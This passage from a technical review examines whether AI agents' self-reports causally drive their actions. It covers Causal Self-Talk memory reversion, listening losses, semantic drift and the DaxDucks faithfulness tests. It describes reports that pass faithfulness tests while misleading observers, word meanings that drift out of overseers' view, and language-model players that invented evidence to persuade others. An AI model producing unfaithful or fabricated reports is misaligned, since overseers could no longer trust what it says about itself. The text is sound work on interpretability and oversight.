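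An agent with a decoder has a similar structure, because g and h both read m_t. Lowe and colleagues suspected their effect could occur wherever actions and messages share layers, but did not claim it would be common.

The causal influence of communication measures listening directly. Calculating it involves holding a game fixed, trying every possible message and recording how the other agent's action probabilities change. The mutual information between message and action within each game is then averaged over 1,000 games. On the reported scale, a message with no effect scores the logarithm of the number of available messages, not zero. The averages were very close to this minimum: 1.408 against 1.386 in 2×2 games, 1.797 against 1.792 in 4×4 games, and 2.303 for both in 8×8 games. The score was within 2% of the minimum in 89.3% of 2×2 games, 97.9% of 4×4 games and 99.9% of 8×8 games.

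The agents ignored the messages because they had little to gain from them. Lowe and colleagues trained additional networks to predict an agent's action from what the other agent could see. These networks were about as accurate without the message as with it, because the payoffs already revealed most of the information in the message. An agent's own report contains no information that the agent doesn't already have.

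Two easier tests would have been misleading. One is to inspect the weights on the message input. If they are all zero, the agent cannot be using the messages, but in these games they were about as large as the weights on the payoffs. The other is to switch the messages off after training and see whether performance drops. It can drop simply because the network's input has become unfamiliar, even if the messages contained nothing useful. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) adds that a channel can help agents learn by giving their networks extra capacity, without carrying any communication.

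Later researchers have used the term "positive listening" in several ways. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, counts an agent as listening even if it processes a message and then disregards it, so an agent could meet this definition without being causally faithful. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) measures how often an agent corrects a wrong decision after receiving messages. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the gain in reward from switching communication on. That measure is sensible for a team but not for an agent's own report, because in the four-room example the agent that obeys its report is causally faithful and earns less reward as a result.

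### Rewarding the agent for reacting

If reward gives an agent no reason to listen, the designer can add one. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to get pairs of agents out of a common dead end. As long as the speaker sends random symbols, the listener does best to ignore them, and as long as the listener ignores them, the speaker has no reason to send anything better. They gave the listener an additional loss:

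L = −Σ_a | π(a | x_t) − π̄(a | x′_t) |

Here x_t is everything the listener has experienced, including the messages, and x′_t is the same history without them. The policy π gives the listener's actual action probabilities. The researchers obtain π̄ by running the same network with zeros in place of the messages and training it to predict π, so π̄ approximates the listener's average behaviour over the messages it might have received. Minimising L widens the gap between π and π̄. The gap is zero for an agent that ignores messages and can be at most 2.

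The researchers tested this on two tasks. In the first, the speaker and the listener each see a different handwritten digit, the speaker sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener has to name the sum of the digits. In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent can find treasure in a set of tunnels but cannot reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search. They also tried a signalling loss, which trains the speaker to send different messages in different situations. They ran each version 50 times and counted the runs in which useful communication developed.

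| Additional loss | Digit sums: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

The listeners in Treasure Hunt also passed a causal test. In the run with the median reward among those trained with both losses, the researchers replaced the messages partway through each episode with the symbol most strongly associated with one tunnel. The listener reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when they left the messages alone.

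Eccles and colleagues warn that the listening loss cannot produce good communication by itself, because most ways of reacting to messages are "actively unhelpful to the task". In the four-room example, suppose the action is the choice of room and two agents receive their own sampled reports. One agent goes to the room its report names, and the other goes to the next room round the building after the one named. Both have an average gap of 0.96, so the loss gives them the same score, but the first agent is right 52% of the time and the second only 16%.

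The loss also has to outweigh the reward the agent gives up by listening. If the right room earns a reward of 1, obeying the report reduces reward by 0.18 and the loss by 0.96, so the agent benefits from obeying only if the designer gives the loss a weight above about 0.19. Because obeying reduces reward, the agent would have an incentive to go back to its memory once the designer removed the loss. The pairs of agents had no such incentive, because the speaker knew a digit or a location that the listener didn't. For them, the loss only had to get communication started, and reward could then sustain it.

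### Later attempts to make messages matter

In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) compared these losses with another method and reported that the losses needed a lot of tuning for each task. In the other method, each agent learns to compress its observation into a message from which a second network can reconstruct the observation. Only reward trains the listener. In a game about identifying pictures, agents scored 0.082 without communication, 0.142 with the two losses and 0.348 with compressed observations. In a task where two agents had to open a red door before a blue one, the scores were 0.123, 0.729 and 0.984, respectively.

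These listeners began to use messages once the messages had a stable meaning. In DaxDucks, labels ground an agent's own report, so it already has a stable meaning, but the re-routed agent makes almost no use of it. Lack of grounding therefore cannot be the main reason the agent ignores its report. The agents that Lin and colleagues trained could learn from one another because each had its own view of the environment.

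The same is true of a system whose receiver has no memory of its own. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models*, Martinez, Li and colleagues (2025) divided a single agent's job between two networks. One sees the recent history and sends a message, and the other chooses the action from the current observation and that message. To train the sender, they measured how far each message moved the receiver's action probabilities from those it would have had with a blank message. They multiplied this influence by an estimate of how much the result helped, or by zero if it did not help. The second factor was justified because random messages had the most influence of all and no benefit. Removing the influence loss slowed learning and lowered final performance in some tasks.

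Another way to give listening a direction is to train the listener to reach the right conclusion. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had language models play a version of Among Us, a game in which a group of players must work out which of them is secretly an imposter. Between messages, the environment asked each player to name the imposter, and training minimised

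L = −log π(q | τ)

where q is the true imposter and τ is everything the player has seen and read. With reward alone, the players lost the ability to identify the imposter and voted at random, even when they began with a model that could already do it. The full method, which also rewarded players for messages that moved others towards the right answer, doubled the win rate of training on reward alone. Most of the improvement came from the listening loss. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) also separates a reward for reading others from a reward for influencing them.

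The reward for influencing other players sometimes led players to invent evidence to persuade the others to vote out the right person. Rewarding a message for its effect can therefore make it less truthful. A designer who rewarded an agent's report for influencing the agent's actions would still need labels to keep the report accurate.

The listening loss used by Sarkar and colleagues would not solve the problem for a single agent. Players in Among Us need the discussion because others have seen things they have not. An agent in DaxDucks can predict where the gavagai is from m_t, and the derivation above shows that adding z_t cannot improve the best possible prediction, so the agent could minimise the loss perfectly without using its report. Reward can favour listening only if the receiver lacks something that the report contains, and in a re-routed agent the receiver has the complete memory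 from which the report came.

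## Reverting the memory so that the agent needs its report

Roy and colleagues proposed Causal Self-Talk (CST), which makes the agent forget so that it has a reason to read its report. During training, just after the agent produces a report, CST replaces the agent's current memory with one from earlier in the same episode. The report then contains information that the agent no longer remembers and can recover only by reading the report.

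### One reversion, step by step

A memory reversion at step t works as follows:

1. The agent, with internal state m_t, draws its report z_t from g(m_t) as usual.
2. The training program replaces m_t with m_t′, the internal state from an earlier step t′.
3. The next observation arrives, and the update function combines it with the current report and the old memory: m̃_(t+1) = f([x_(t+1), z_t], m_t′).
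4. The policy computes action probabilities from the result: π̃_(t+1) = h(m̃_(t+1)).

The tilde marks values that follow a reversion. The agent has to write its report before the memory is replaced, because a report written from m_t′ would again contain nothing that the memory lacked.

In the four-room example, the agent's memory gave the green room a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. Suppose now that t′ = 0, so the agent goes back to the blank memory with which it began the episode. Without its report it can only guess. The report still comes from the lost memory, so obeying it succeeds as often as before:

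| Memory when choosing a room | Success without the report | Success when obeying the report |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 70% | 52% |
| Blank | 25% | 52% |

An agent that keeps its memory and obeys with probability λ succeeds with probability 0.70 − 0.18λ. After a reversion, its success probability is 0.25 + 0.27λ, so reinforcement learning increases λ.

The report now also contains information that the memory lacks. If all four rooms are equally likely at first, identifying the right one takes 2 bits. One report drawn from a belief of 0.7 provides 0.24 bits on average, and one drawn from a belief of 0.925 provides 1.18 bits.

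This training also prepares the agent for the causal test. Because its memory is blank, the agent has nothing to check the report against. If an experimenter changes "green" to "blue", the agent can't tell that it didn't write "blue" itself, so it goes to the blue room.

The designer still has to choose what counts as a good recovery. Roy and colleagues offer three targets: earning reward, restoring the memory and restoring the behaviour.

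### CST-RL: earning reward after a reversion

In the reward version, CST-RL, the agent carries on in the live environment with its reverted memory and learns from the reward that follows. In DaxDucks the loop looks like this:

```
m = m_0
z = a report drawn from g(m)
for each step of the episode:
    x = the next observation
    with probability 0.03:  m = m_0     # memory reversion
    m = f([x, z], m)                    # z comes from the lost memory
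    take an action drawn from h(m)
    z = a report drawn from g(m)

training: adjust f and h to increase reward
          adjust g to match the labels
```

The agent's memory reverts with probability 0.03 at each step, which is about once every 33 steps, or 150 times in an episode. The agent usually takes 25 steps per duck, so what it learns about the tags rarely lasts more than a trial or two unless it passes through a report.

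For a reversion at step t, training increases the expected discounted reward

E[r_(t+1) + γ r_(t+2) + γ² r_(t+3) + …]

where r is the reward at each step, the actions come from the policy after the reversion, and γ is 0.95. A duck 25 steps away is worth 0.28 of an immediate one, and a duck 50 steps away only 0.08. Most of the incentive to read a report therefore comes from the current trial. The agent has less reason to recover the places of tags that it may need later.

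CST-RL requires extra experience, because a stored episode cannot show what would have happened after a reversion. While its reports are still poor, the agent also receives less reward during training than it would with its memory intact.

The reward gradient reaches h and f in the usual way, but it does not pass back through the report, because the report is a discrete random draw. To train the decoder on reward, the designer would have to treat the report as another action and reinforce reports that led to high reward. Otherwise, the labels determine how the agent writes its reports, and reward determines how it reads them.

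### CST-MR: restoring the memory

The other two versions work in replay, meaning that they train on stored episodes without acting in the environment again. The training program takes a stored observation and report, combines them with an older memory, and compares the outcome with what actually happened next. In the memory-matching version, CST-MR, the comparison is the squared distance between the rebuilt memory and the true one:

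L_MR = ‖m̃_(t+1) − m_(t+1)‖²

A designer multiplies this loss by a chosen weight and adds it to the agent's ordinary losses. In DaxDucks, Roy and colleagues computed it at every time step. The loss gives f a detailed target after a single update, and the agent never has to act with a damaged memory.

Restoring the memory from the report is difficult because a one-hot report with 256 possible values holds at most 8 bits, while the agent's LSTM has 512 units. For any one observation and old memory, f can produce at most 256 different memories, one for each report. The true memory may also reflect things the report doesn't cover, such as the agent's recent path, its speed and how long ago it last saw a tag.

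Squared distance gives every number in the memory the same weight, whether or not the policy uses it. If a unit with no effect on behaviour varies widely, it can contribute more to the loss than the units that hold the tags. When several memories fit the same report, f minimises the loss by producing their average, which may not resemble any of them.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of information that such a loss cannot reward. In it, a vector is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that rules out the last two removes half of the possibilities, but the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0), so the best achievable loss stays the same. If an agent turned left in the first two states and right in the other two, this description would fully determine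 its action, but CST-MR would not reward it.

If the gradient can change m_(t+1) as well as m̃_(t+1), training can also reduce the loss by discarding information the agent needs from the true memory, which makes that memory simpler and easier to rebuild. Stopping the gradient at m_(t+1) removes this direct incentive, but f produces both memories, so a change that helps with one can still disturb the other.

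Longer reports can restore much more. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activation vector in a few short paragraphs, and a third model to rebuild the vector from the text alone. The rebuilt vectors accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals. They trained the describing model by reinforcement learning, with the negative squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors as its reward, and the rebuilding model by ordinary regression. A designer could train the decoder in CST-MR in the same way. However, the model being described does not receive the text as it runs, so good reconstruction in their system is not evidence of causal faithfulness.

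A transformer poses a different problem because its memory is a list that grows with every observation. Reverting to step t′ shortens the list, and the squared distance between lists of different lengths is undefined. Roy and colleagues name variable-length memories and very large memories as possible theoretical barriers to CST-MR.

### CST-PD: restoring the behaviour

The policy-matching version, CST-PD, compares action probabilities instead of memories. PD stands for policy distillation, which means training one policy to imitate another. Here both belong to the same agent, one with its true memory and one with the memory it rebuilt from its report:

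L_PD = Σ_(k>0) γ(k) × KL(π_(t+k) ‖ π̃_(t+k))

The sum runs over the steps after the reversion, and γ(k) sets the weight of each. For a single choice among four rooms, suppose the true policy gives the green room 0.85 and each of the others 0.05. An agent with a blank memory that ignores its report gives every room 0.25. The divergence is

0.85 × ln(0.85 / 0.25) + 3 × 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.80

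The loss is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Reading the report reduces this loss. Suppose the agent draws its report at random from its belief, which gives the likeliest room 0.7 and each other room 0.1, while its true policy gives them 0.85 and 0.05. When the report names the green room, green is the likeliest room 70% of the time. The best imitation averages the true policies over all the cases that lead to this report. It gives green 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.61 and each other room 0.13, and the average divergence falls to about 0.51 nats. The remaining loss comes from the random draw. If the agent always reported the likeliest room, it could reproduce its policy exactly and the loss would be zero.

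In this example, CST-PD teaches the agent to go to the reported room 61% of the time. CST-RL would teach it to go there every time, because the reported room is the best available choice even when the report is unreliable. This may partly explain why CST-RL had the largest causal effect in DaxDucks, although the agent there chooses movements rather than a single room.

CST-PD ignores any part of the memory that has no effect on action, so a report of 8 bits, or even 2, can be enough if it contains what the next decision depends on. CST-PD rewards a change to the policy only if it brings the policy closer to the undisturbed agent's, whereas the influence loss of Martinez and colleagues rewarded helpful changes to the receiver's policy.

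However, stored episodes can reveal what the agent will do even without the report. Suppose the true agent starts walking to the green room at step t+1. By step t+10, the stored images show the green room straight ahead, and a copy with a reverted memory can match the true policy by walking forward, whatever the report contains. The report matters most before the agent has visibly committed to a direction. Roy and colleagues divided each episode into blocks, with a 0.03 probability of starting a new block at each step, and weighted all steps within a block equally. Many blocks must therefore include long stretches of walking that contribute little to learning to read the report. Roy and colleagues suggest that richer imitation methods might better capture the important features of behaviour.

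In principle, a designer can limit how much CST-PD or CST-MR disturbs the agent by updating only f, or by applying the method after the agent has learned the task. But f still has to change either way, and the agent's ordinary behaviour also depends on f.

### Training on swapped internal values

The two replay versions resemble a method from supervised learning. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention training. A designer first writes a small causal model of how a task should work and assigns each of its variables to a group of units in the network. The network then processes two inputs, called the base and the source. The training program inserts the source's values for one group of units into the base run and trains the network to give the output that the causal model gives after the same swap:

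L = Σ_(b,s) Loss(output of the causal model after the swap, output of the network after the swap)

The sum covers pairs of base inputs b and source inputs s. If the loss reaches zero, the causal model is an accurate high-level description of the network, in the sense that matching interventions on the model and the network have matching effects.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "A and B" correctly for all four inputs. One hidden unit should stand for A and the other for B, and the network outputs true if their sum exceeds 1. When A is true and B is false, the A unit has the value 0.45. When A is false and B is true, the B unit has the value 0.5. Inserting the B unit's 0.5 into the first run should make both A and B true, but the sum is 0.95, so the network outputs false. Of the 32 possible swaps, 6 fail in this way, and testing the network on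 normal inputs could not have revealed these failures. A single training update corrected all six and left the network's ordinary answers unchanged.

In CST, the base run is the one with the old memory, and the value inserted into it is the current report. The correct outcome comes from the agent's own undisturbed run, so nobody has to write a causal model of the task. This makes CST easier to apply, but its guarantee is weaker. A CST-PD loss of zero means that the report, the old memory and the observations together are enough to reproduce the agent's behaviour in the stored episodes, but the agent may not have relied on the report where the observations also gave the answer.

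Interchange intervention training also differs from CST in its gradient, which flows back through both the base run and the source run because the inserted value is a set of continuous numbers. In CST, the gradient stops at the random draw, so it doesn't reach the run that wrote the report.

Geiger and colleagues compared their method with multi-task training, in which a network also learns to predict the causal model's variables from its own activations. This is essentially a decoder whose gradient can change the network. On a vision task, a navigation task and a language task, networks trained on swaps followed the causal model more closely, as expected, since the method optimises almost exactly that. They also did better on tests of systematic generalisation, which is more informative because the swaps did not train for it directly. The designer still has to choose which units represent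 which variables, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) notes that different choices can give different results.

### Useful reports and true reports

Roy and colleagues warn that CST-RL may have succeeded because writing a faithful report and earning reward coincide so closely in DaxDucks. It takes only a small change to separate them. Suppose the blue room is 10 steps away and the green room 20, and that the agent's memory gives green a probability of 0.5 and blue 0.4. Counting only the first room it visits, and with the same discount as before, the expected rewards are

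green: 0.5 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.18

blue: 0.4 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.24

The agent should try the blue room first. If it tends to go where its report points, and reward also trains the decoder, training will favour the report "The gavagai is in the blue room," even though green is more likely given the agent's memory. The report then works as an instruction, although it still reads as a statement of belief. Neither faithfulness score would reveal this, since the agent goes to the room it names and would also go to a different room if an experimenter substituted that room in the report. CST-PD has the same weakness if its loss trains the decoder, because the policy it imitates also goes to the blue room first.

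The reward and policy targets favour different reports in the earlier toy memory, where the policy uses the unreliable unit u and ignores v, which is always right. After a reversion, a report based on v leads the agent to the gavagai every time, so CST-RL favours it. CST-PD favours a report based on u, because only u predicts where the undisturbed agent would have gone. Grounding favours v as well, because the labels match it. Grounding and reward therefore both favour a report that is true of the ducks but misleads about the agent, and it remains misleading until further training teaches the policy to use v.

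Although CST-RL had the stronger effect, Roy and colleagues consider CST-PD attractive because its target is the agent's current behaviour, good or bad. CST-RL trains the agent to do well after a reversion, which may not be what it would have done otherwise.

### Semantic drift

Without labels, none of the three targets would determine what the words in a report mean. Suppose the decoder swaps "green" and "blue" in every report, and f swaps them back before using them. The rebuilt memory, the policy and the reward would not change, but a person reading the reports would be wrong about both rooms. Only the label loss in training would change. With a belief of 0.925 in the green room, the average label loss is 0.35 nats for honest reports and 3.60 nats for swapped ones.

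Researchers call this kind of gradual change semantic drift. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, studied it in agents with two parts, an instructor that writes instructions in English and an executor that carries them out. In their simplest case, the instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and the executor pushes a button. Reward depends on the shape and the button but not on the words, so the agent earns the maximum whether it uses both phrases in their ordinary sense or swaps their meanings.

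Let θ_I be the probability that the instructor uses the phrases in their ordinary sense, and θ_E the probability that the executor does. Gradient learning raises each of them only while the other is above ½. Jacob and colleagues proved that the pair ends up with reversed meanings whenever θ_I + θ_E starts below 1. For example, an executor that starts at 0.7 usually interprets the phrases correctly, but if the instructor starts at 0.2, the executor will learn that "push red" means pushing the blue button.

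The same equations show how grounding can prevent this. If labels keep θ_I above ½, the gradient on θ_E is always positive and the executor learns the ordinary meaning. In CST, labels for the decoder can therefore stabilise how f reads the reports, even though no label applies to f directly.

Jacob and colleagues proposed a different remedy, in which several instructors with different tasks share one executor. In the button game, a second task reverses which button is right for each shape. If both instructors start with the same habits, the effects of their early mistakes on the executor cancel out, so an executor that starts above ½ keeps the ordinary meanings.

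Another test used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players build armies. The agent first learned from 76,045 human examples of instructions and the actions that followed, and then trained only on winning or losing. The instructor could choose only from 500 common human instructions, so its sentences always looked normal. Reinforcement learning raised the win rate from 30.3% to 65.7%, but the executor began to build units other than the ones named. Summed over unit types, the probability of building the wrong unit was 2.98 with ordinary training and 1.98 when the executor trained on three versions of the game. The agent trained on three versions also won more often, in 76.5% of games.

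Some words drifted more than others. The executor often built a spearman when the instruction named a swordman. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this happened because spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so an executor that misread the word won more often. They did not test this explanation separately, but it is plausible. Labels on the writer alone can't rule out such misreadings, because reward can favour an executor that does something else even when every instruction accurately states what the instructor wants.

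Recent work on language models supports the distinction between training on reward and training on fixed examples. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before answering, and measures drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output. It proves that drift has no upper limit when reward depends only on the final answer, but has one when the model trains on fixed examples of reasoning. The proof covers only how much drift is possible, and a model trained on reward need not drift at all.

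Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the problem, and tried to predict the answer. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after training on reward than after training on examples. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. About two-thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after its answer, so it had less need to develop new ways of reasoning. Readability is only an indirect measure of meaning, but the results fit the view that reward causes drift mainly when a model has to learn something new.

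Starting from good plain English does not guarantee true reports either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with text summaries and penalised the writer for moving far from its starting style. The descriptions stayed readable, but they often contained false details about the text the model had been processing. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. By the end, 78% to 84% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Another model could still pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time using only these descriptions.

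*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more extreme test, in which the writer started from deliberately implausible statements. This writer reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as one with a normal start, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. With a normal start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proved that no reconstruction score can detect a consistent change in what words mean, such as swapping "green" and "blue". In his experiments, however, private codes of this kind did not explain why the descriptions were unreliable. The descriptions usually identified the right conversation but gave little help in telling a true account from a similar false one. Training had never required the writer to rule out the false one. In CST,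 a report could likewise help f recover the right behaviour but be wrong about everything else, and labels prevent this only for the facts they cover.

### How far back to revert

Roy and colleagues used t′ = 0 in all their experiments, which amounts to dropout on the whole memory. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off random units of a network so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them. Here it switches off all the memory units together. With t′ = 0, an episode of 5,000 steps provides about 5,000 possible reversions. Allowing every earlier step as t′ raises the number to about 5,000²/2, or 12.5 million, and taking old memories from other episodes would raise it further.

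The choice also affects when the agent uses its report. A blank memory is easy to recognise, so the agent can learn to follow its report when its memory is blank and ignore it otherwise. Following the report after a reversion then helps the agent even if reversions are rare, but in normal operation the agent may use its report no more than a re-routed decoder does. In their tests, Roy and colleagues therefore had to reset the memory to m_0 whenever they injected a new report.

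The agent may be unable to tell that a memory from the middle of the episode is out of date, because it looks like any other. Suppose the tags have moved since then, so that the old memory is right only 25% of the time, and that a fraction ρ of all decisions follow such a reversion. In the four-room example, an agent that relies on its memory succeeds with probability 0.70 − 0.45ρ, and one that obeys its report succeeds with probability 0.52. Obeying is better only if ρ is above 0.4. With a belief of 0.925, the threshold falls to 0.1 because the reports are less noisy. If the agent reported the likeliest room instead of a random draw, obeying would succeed as often as relying on memory when the memory was current, so it would be better overall for any ρ above zero.

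The distance between t and t′ determines what the agent can learn from a reversion. Two steps chosen at random from an episode are about 1,670 steps apart on average, or 67 trials at the usual pace. The chance of no reshuffle in 67 trials is below 0.1%, so most random pairs combine a current report with a memory of an old arrangement. These pairs train the agent to trust the report over a memory that may encode the wrong arrangement with high confidence, as it must when an experimenter edits its report without resetting its memory. When the gap is only two trials, the tags stay in place 81% of the time, so the report often repeats what the old memory already contains.

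With t′ = 0, the report has to supply everything the agent's behaviour depends on but the agent cannot see. Four tag locations are nearly enough in DaxDucks, but no short report would be enough in a richer environment. Roy and colleagues expect that an agent reverted to a later memory could combine a partial report with what it still remembers, so the report would need to cover only what had changed since t′.

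## What the DaxDucks experiments showed and what they left untested

Roy and colleagues compared five kinds of agent on DaxDucks: one with an ordinary decoder, one with a re-routed decoder and one for each version of CST. They found that memory reversion teaches an agent to follow its report when its memory is blank. They did not test whether an agent that still has its memory also follows its report.

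### The agents and the two scores

All five agents had the same basic design. A ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, encoded the camera picture, and an LSTM with 256 units encoded the text. The memory was a second LSTM with 512 units, which received both encodings along with the agent's previous action and reward. The decoder had 32 hidden units for one-hot reports and 512 for sentences.

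During training, 4,096 actors collected experience in parallel for one central learner. The actors used slightly outdated copies of the policy, so the learning algorithm, V-trace, reweighted their experience to correct for the difference. A run took 12 to 48 hours. Roy and colleagues trained each method 5 to 10 times with different random starts and did not tune the settings extensively.

Every reversion restored the blank starting memory (t′ = 0). The CST-RL agent experienced a reversion only about every 33 steps, while CST-MR simulated one at every stored step. The three versions therefore differed in both their training target and how much practice they provided, so their ranking is weak evidence about which target is best.

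The correlational score averages over every moment the agent spends in the middle room, so a trial in which it lingers there counts for more. The causal score counts each trial once. Random reports would score 25% on either measure. If an agent follows the injected report on a fraction λ of trials and ignores it on the rest, its causal score is

λ + (1 − λ) × ¼ = 0.25 + 0.75λ

A score of 28%, for example, would mean that the agent followed the report on only 4% of trials.

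### Results for one-hot reports and sentences

All the agents earned similarly high reward, so differences in task performance don't explain the differences in causal faithfulness. With one-hot reports, the CST agents had about the same correlational faithfulness as the two baselines. Roy and colleagues plot the scores and describe them in words. The ordinary decoder showed no causal faithfulness, as its structure guarantees. The re-routed decoder scored slightly above chance. They call this effect "relatively tiny", although earlier in the paper they write that the decoder made "no measurable progress". All three versions of CST raised causal faithfulness substantially.

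Sentence reports gave weaker results overall. CST-RL had the largest effect and CST-PD a moderate one. CST-MR either disrupted task learning or failed to make the reports causally faithful. This is unsurprising, because CST-MR has to rebuild the whole memory, and a sentence provides even less information for this than a one-hot report. The instruction already gives the tag, so the sentence adds only the room, at most 2 bits.

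Roy and colleagues suggest that one-hot reports did better because they cover all four tags. The three tags not named in the instruction cannot help the agent choose its next room in the causal test, so any advantage from reporting them must come from training. After a reversion, a one-hot report can restore the information the agent needs for the next few trials, while a sentence about the gavagai doesn't help once the instruction changes to "Collect a dax." But the two kinds of agent also differed in the size and type of their decoders, and only one kind had to interpret words. Testing one-hot reports about the instructed tag alone would separate these explanations.

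The causal test also suited CST-RL better than the other two versions. An agent in this test acts in the live environment just after losing its memory, which is what CST-RL agents practise. CST-PD and CST-MR agents train only on stored episodes, where the next observation is always the one that followed a good decision, so they get no practice at recovering from their own mistakes after a reversion.

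The paper does not state whether the experimenters also reset the memory of the baseline agents. This doesn't matter for the ordinary decoder, which scores 25% either way. But if they left the re-routed agent's memory intact, the comparison with CST changed both the training and the condition of the memory. If they reset it, the re-routed agent's training was misleading for this test. Its memory is blank at the start of every episode, but the report it receives then comes from that same blank memory and contains no information about where the tags are, so the agent had no reason to learn that a report could be informative when its memory was blank.

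### Guiding the agent with true reports

In the causal test, the injected report names a random room, so it is usually false. Roy and colleagues also tested whether true reports could help the agent earn reward, which they call semantic control. They first measured each agent's reward under two reference conditions. In one, the environment reshuffled the tags on every trial, so the agent's memory of them was useless. In the other, the tags never moved, so the agent could learn their places once.

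The gap between these conditions comes from searching. If the right duck is equally likely to be in any of the four rooms, an agent that checks them one by one visits (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 rooms on average to find it. An agent that knows the tag's location visits one.

The experimenters then reshuffled the tags on every trial but injected a correct report at the start of each. If R stands for reward per episode, the benefit can be expressed as a share of the gap:

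(R_injected − R_always shuffled) / (R_never shuffled − R_always shuffled)

An agent that ignores the reports scores 0 on this scale, and one that does as well with them as with a perfect memory scores 1. CST agents could use the injected information, and CST-RL agents used it most effectively.

This result rules out some trivial explanations of the causal score. An agent that reacted to the injection without identifying the room from it would still have to search. However, the test doesn't make the agent choose between the report and a useful memory. When the tags move on every trial, resetting the memory deletes only outdated information about them, so the agent has nothing better than the report to rely on.

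### The missing test with an intact memory

Whenever they injected a report into a CST agent, the experimenters also reset its memory to m_0. The causal score therefore estimates

P(next room is r′ | report set to "τ is in r′", memory set to m_0)

A person who wants to know whether a working agent is acting on its report needs a different quantity:

P(next room is r′ | report set to "τ is in r′", memory left as it was)

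The first can be close to 1 while the second is no better than chance. This can happen even if the agent has no special mechanism for recognising a blank memory. Suppose its memory assigns probability 0.925 to the green room and 0.025 to each other room, and an experimenter changes its report from "green" to "blue". The memory favours green over blue by ln(0.925 / 0.025) = 3.61 on the log-odds scale. During reversions, the agent has learned that when a report is drawn from a belief this strong, the named room is right 85.75% of the time and each of the others 4.75%. The changed report therefore favours blue over green by ln(0.8575 / 0.0475) = 2.89.

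If the agent adds the two as though they were independent evidence, green still leads by 0.72, making it about twice as likely as blue, so the agent goes to the green room. When its memory is blank, it has only the report, so it goes to the blue room. This agent would score 100% in the published test, but no edit to its report would change its route while its memory favored one room this strongly. The agent has no reward incentive to change, because it does best by using its memory when it has one and its report when it doesn't.

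Such an agent would resemble the small network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, where an edit worked only through a dormant pathway, one with no effect in normal operation. Using only natural values does not rule this out. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that an edit can activate such a pathway without exceeding the size of ordinary differences between a network's states. In DaxDucks, the blank memory and the injected report both occur in normal episodes, but an informative report accompanies a blank memory only when someone has reset the memory. The path from report to action could be dormant in normal episodes.

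This matters most for checking an agent while it runs, which Roy and colleagues consider a main benefit of causal faithfulness. To find out whether an agent is going to the green room because of its report, a user has to erase the memory that might be the real cause. If the agent then follows an edited report, the user learns how it behaves without its memory but still doesn't know what was guiding it before.

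The experiments showed that the agent had learned to translate reports into behaviour, which no ordinary decoder makes possible. Someone could use this translation to restart an agent with new instructions about where things are. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that using t′ = 0 requires a reset "in order to effectively intervene" on the report. They propose reverting to later memories as well, which is reasonable, but they did not test it.

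### Obeying a report and writing an accurate one

A high causal score is also weak evidence of how the agent writes its reports, because following a planted report depends on the update function f and writing an accurate one depends on the decoder g. The table gives the expected scores of four hypothetical agents whose memory assigns 0.925 to one room. It assumes that each agent sticks with the first report of a trial and the injected room is chosen at random.

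| Agent | Correlational score | Causal score, blank memory | Causal score, intact memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never uses its report | 92.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Uses its report only when its memory is blank | 92.5% | 100% | 25% |
| Always obeys its report | 85.75% | 100% | 100% |
| Always obeys, but writes reports at random | 25% | 100% | 100% |

The last agent is perfectly obedient, but its reports reveal nothing about its memory. Its low correlational score shows this, which is a good reason to publish both scores. However, the two published scores barely distinguish the second agent from the third. Only the test with an intact memory separates them clearly, by showing whether the report guides the agent or is only available as a backup.

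Testing accuracy requires an intervention in the other direction: change what guides the agent, then check whether the report changes to match. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) formalises this idea for language models. The researchers insert a factor into the model's prompt and record two values. The influence I is 1 if the factor changes the model's decision and 0 otherwise. The mention M is 1 if the model's explanation cites the factor and 0 otherwise. A faithful explanation mentions the factor if and only if it made a difference, so the measure across a whole dataset is

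faithfulness = Corr(I, M)

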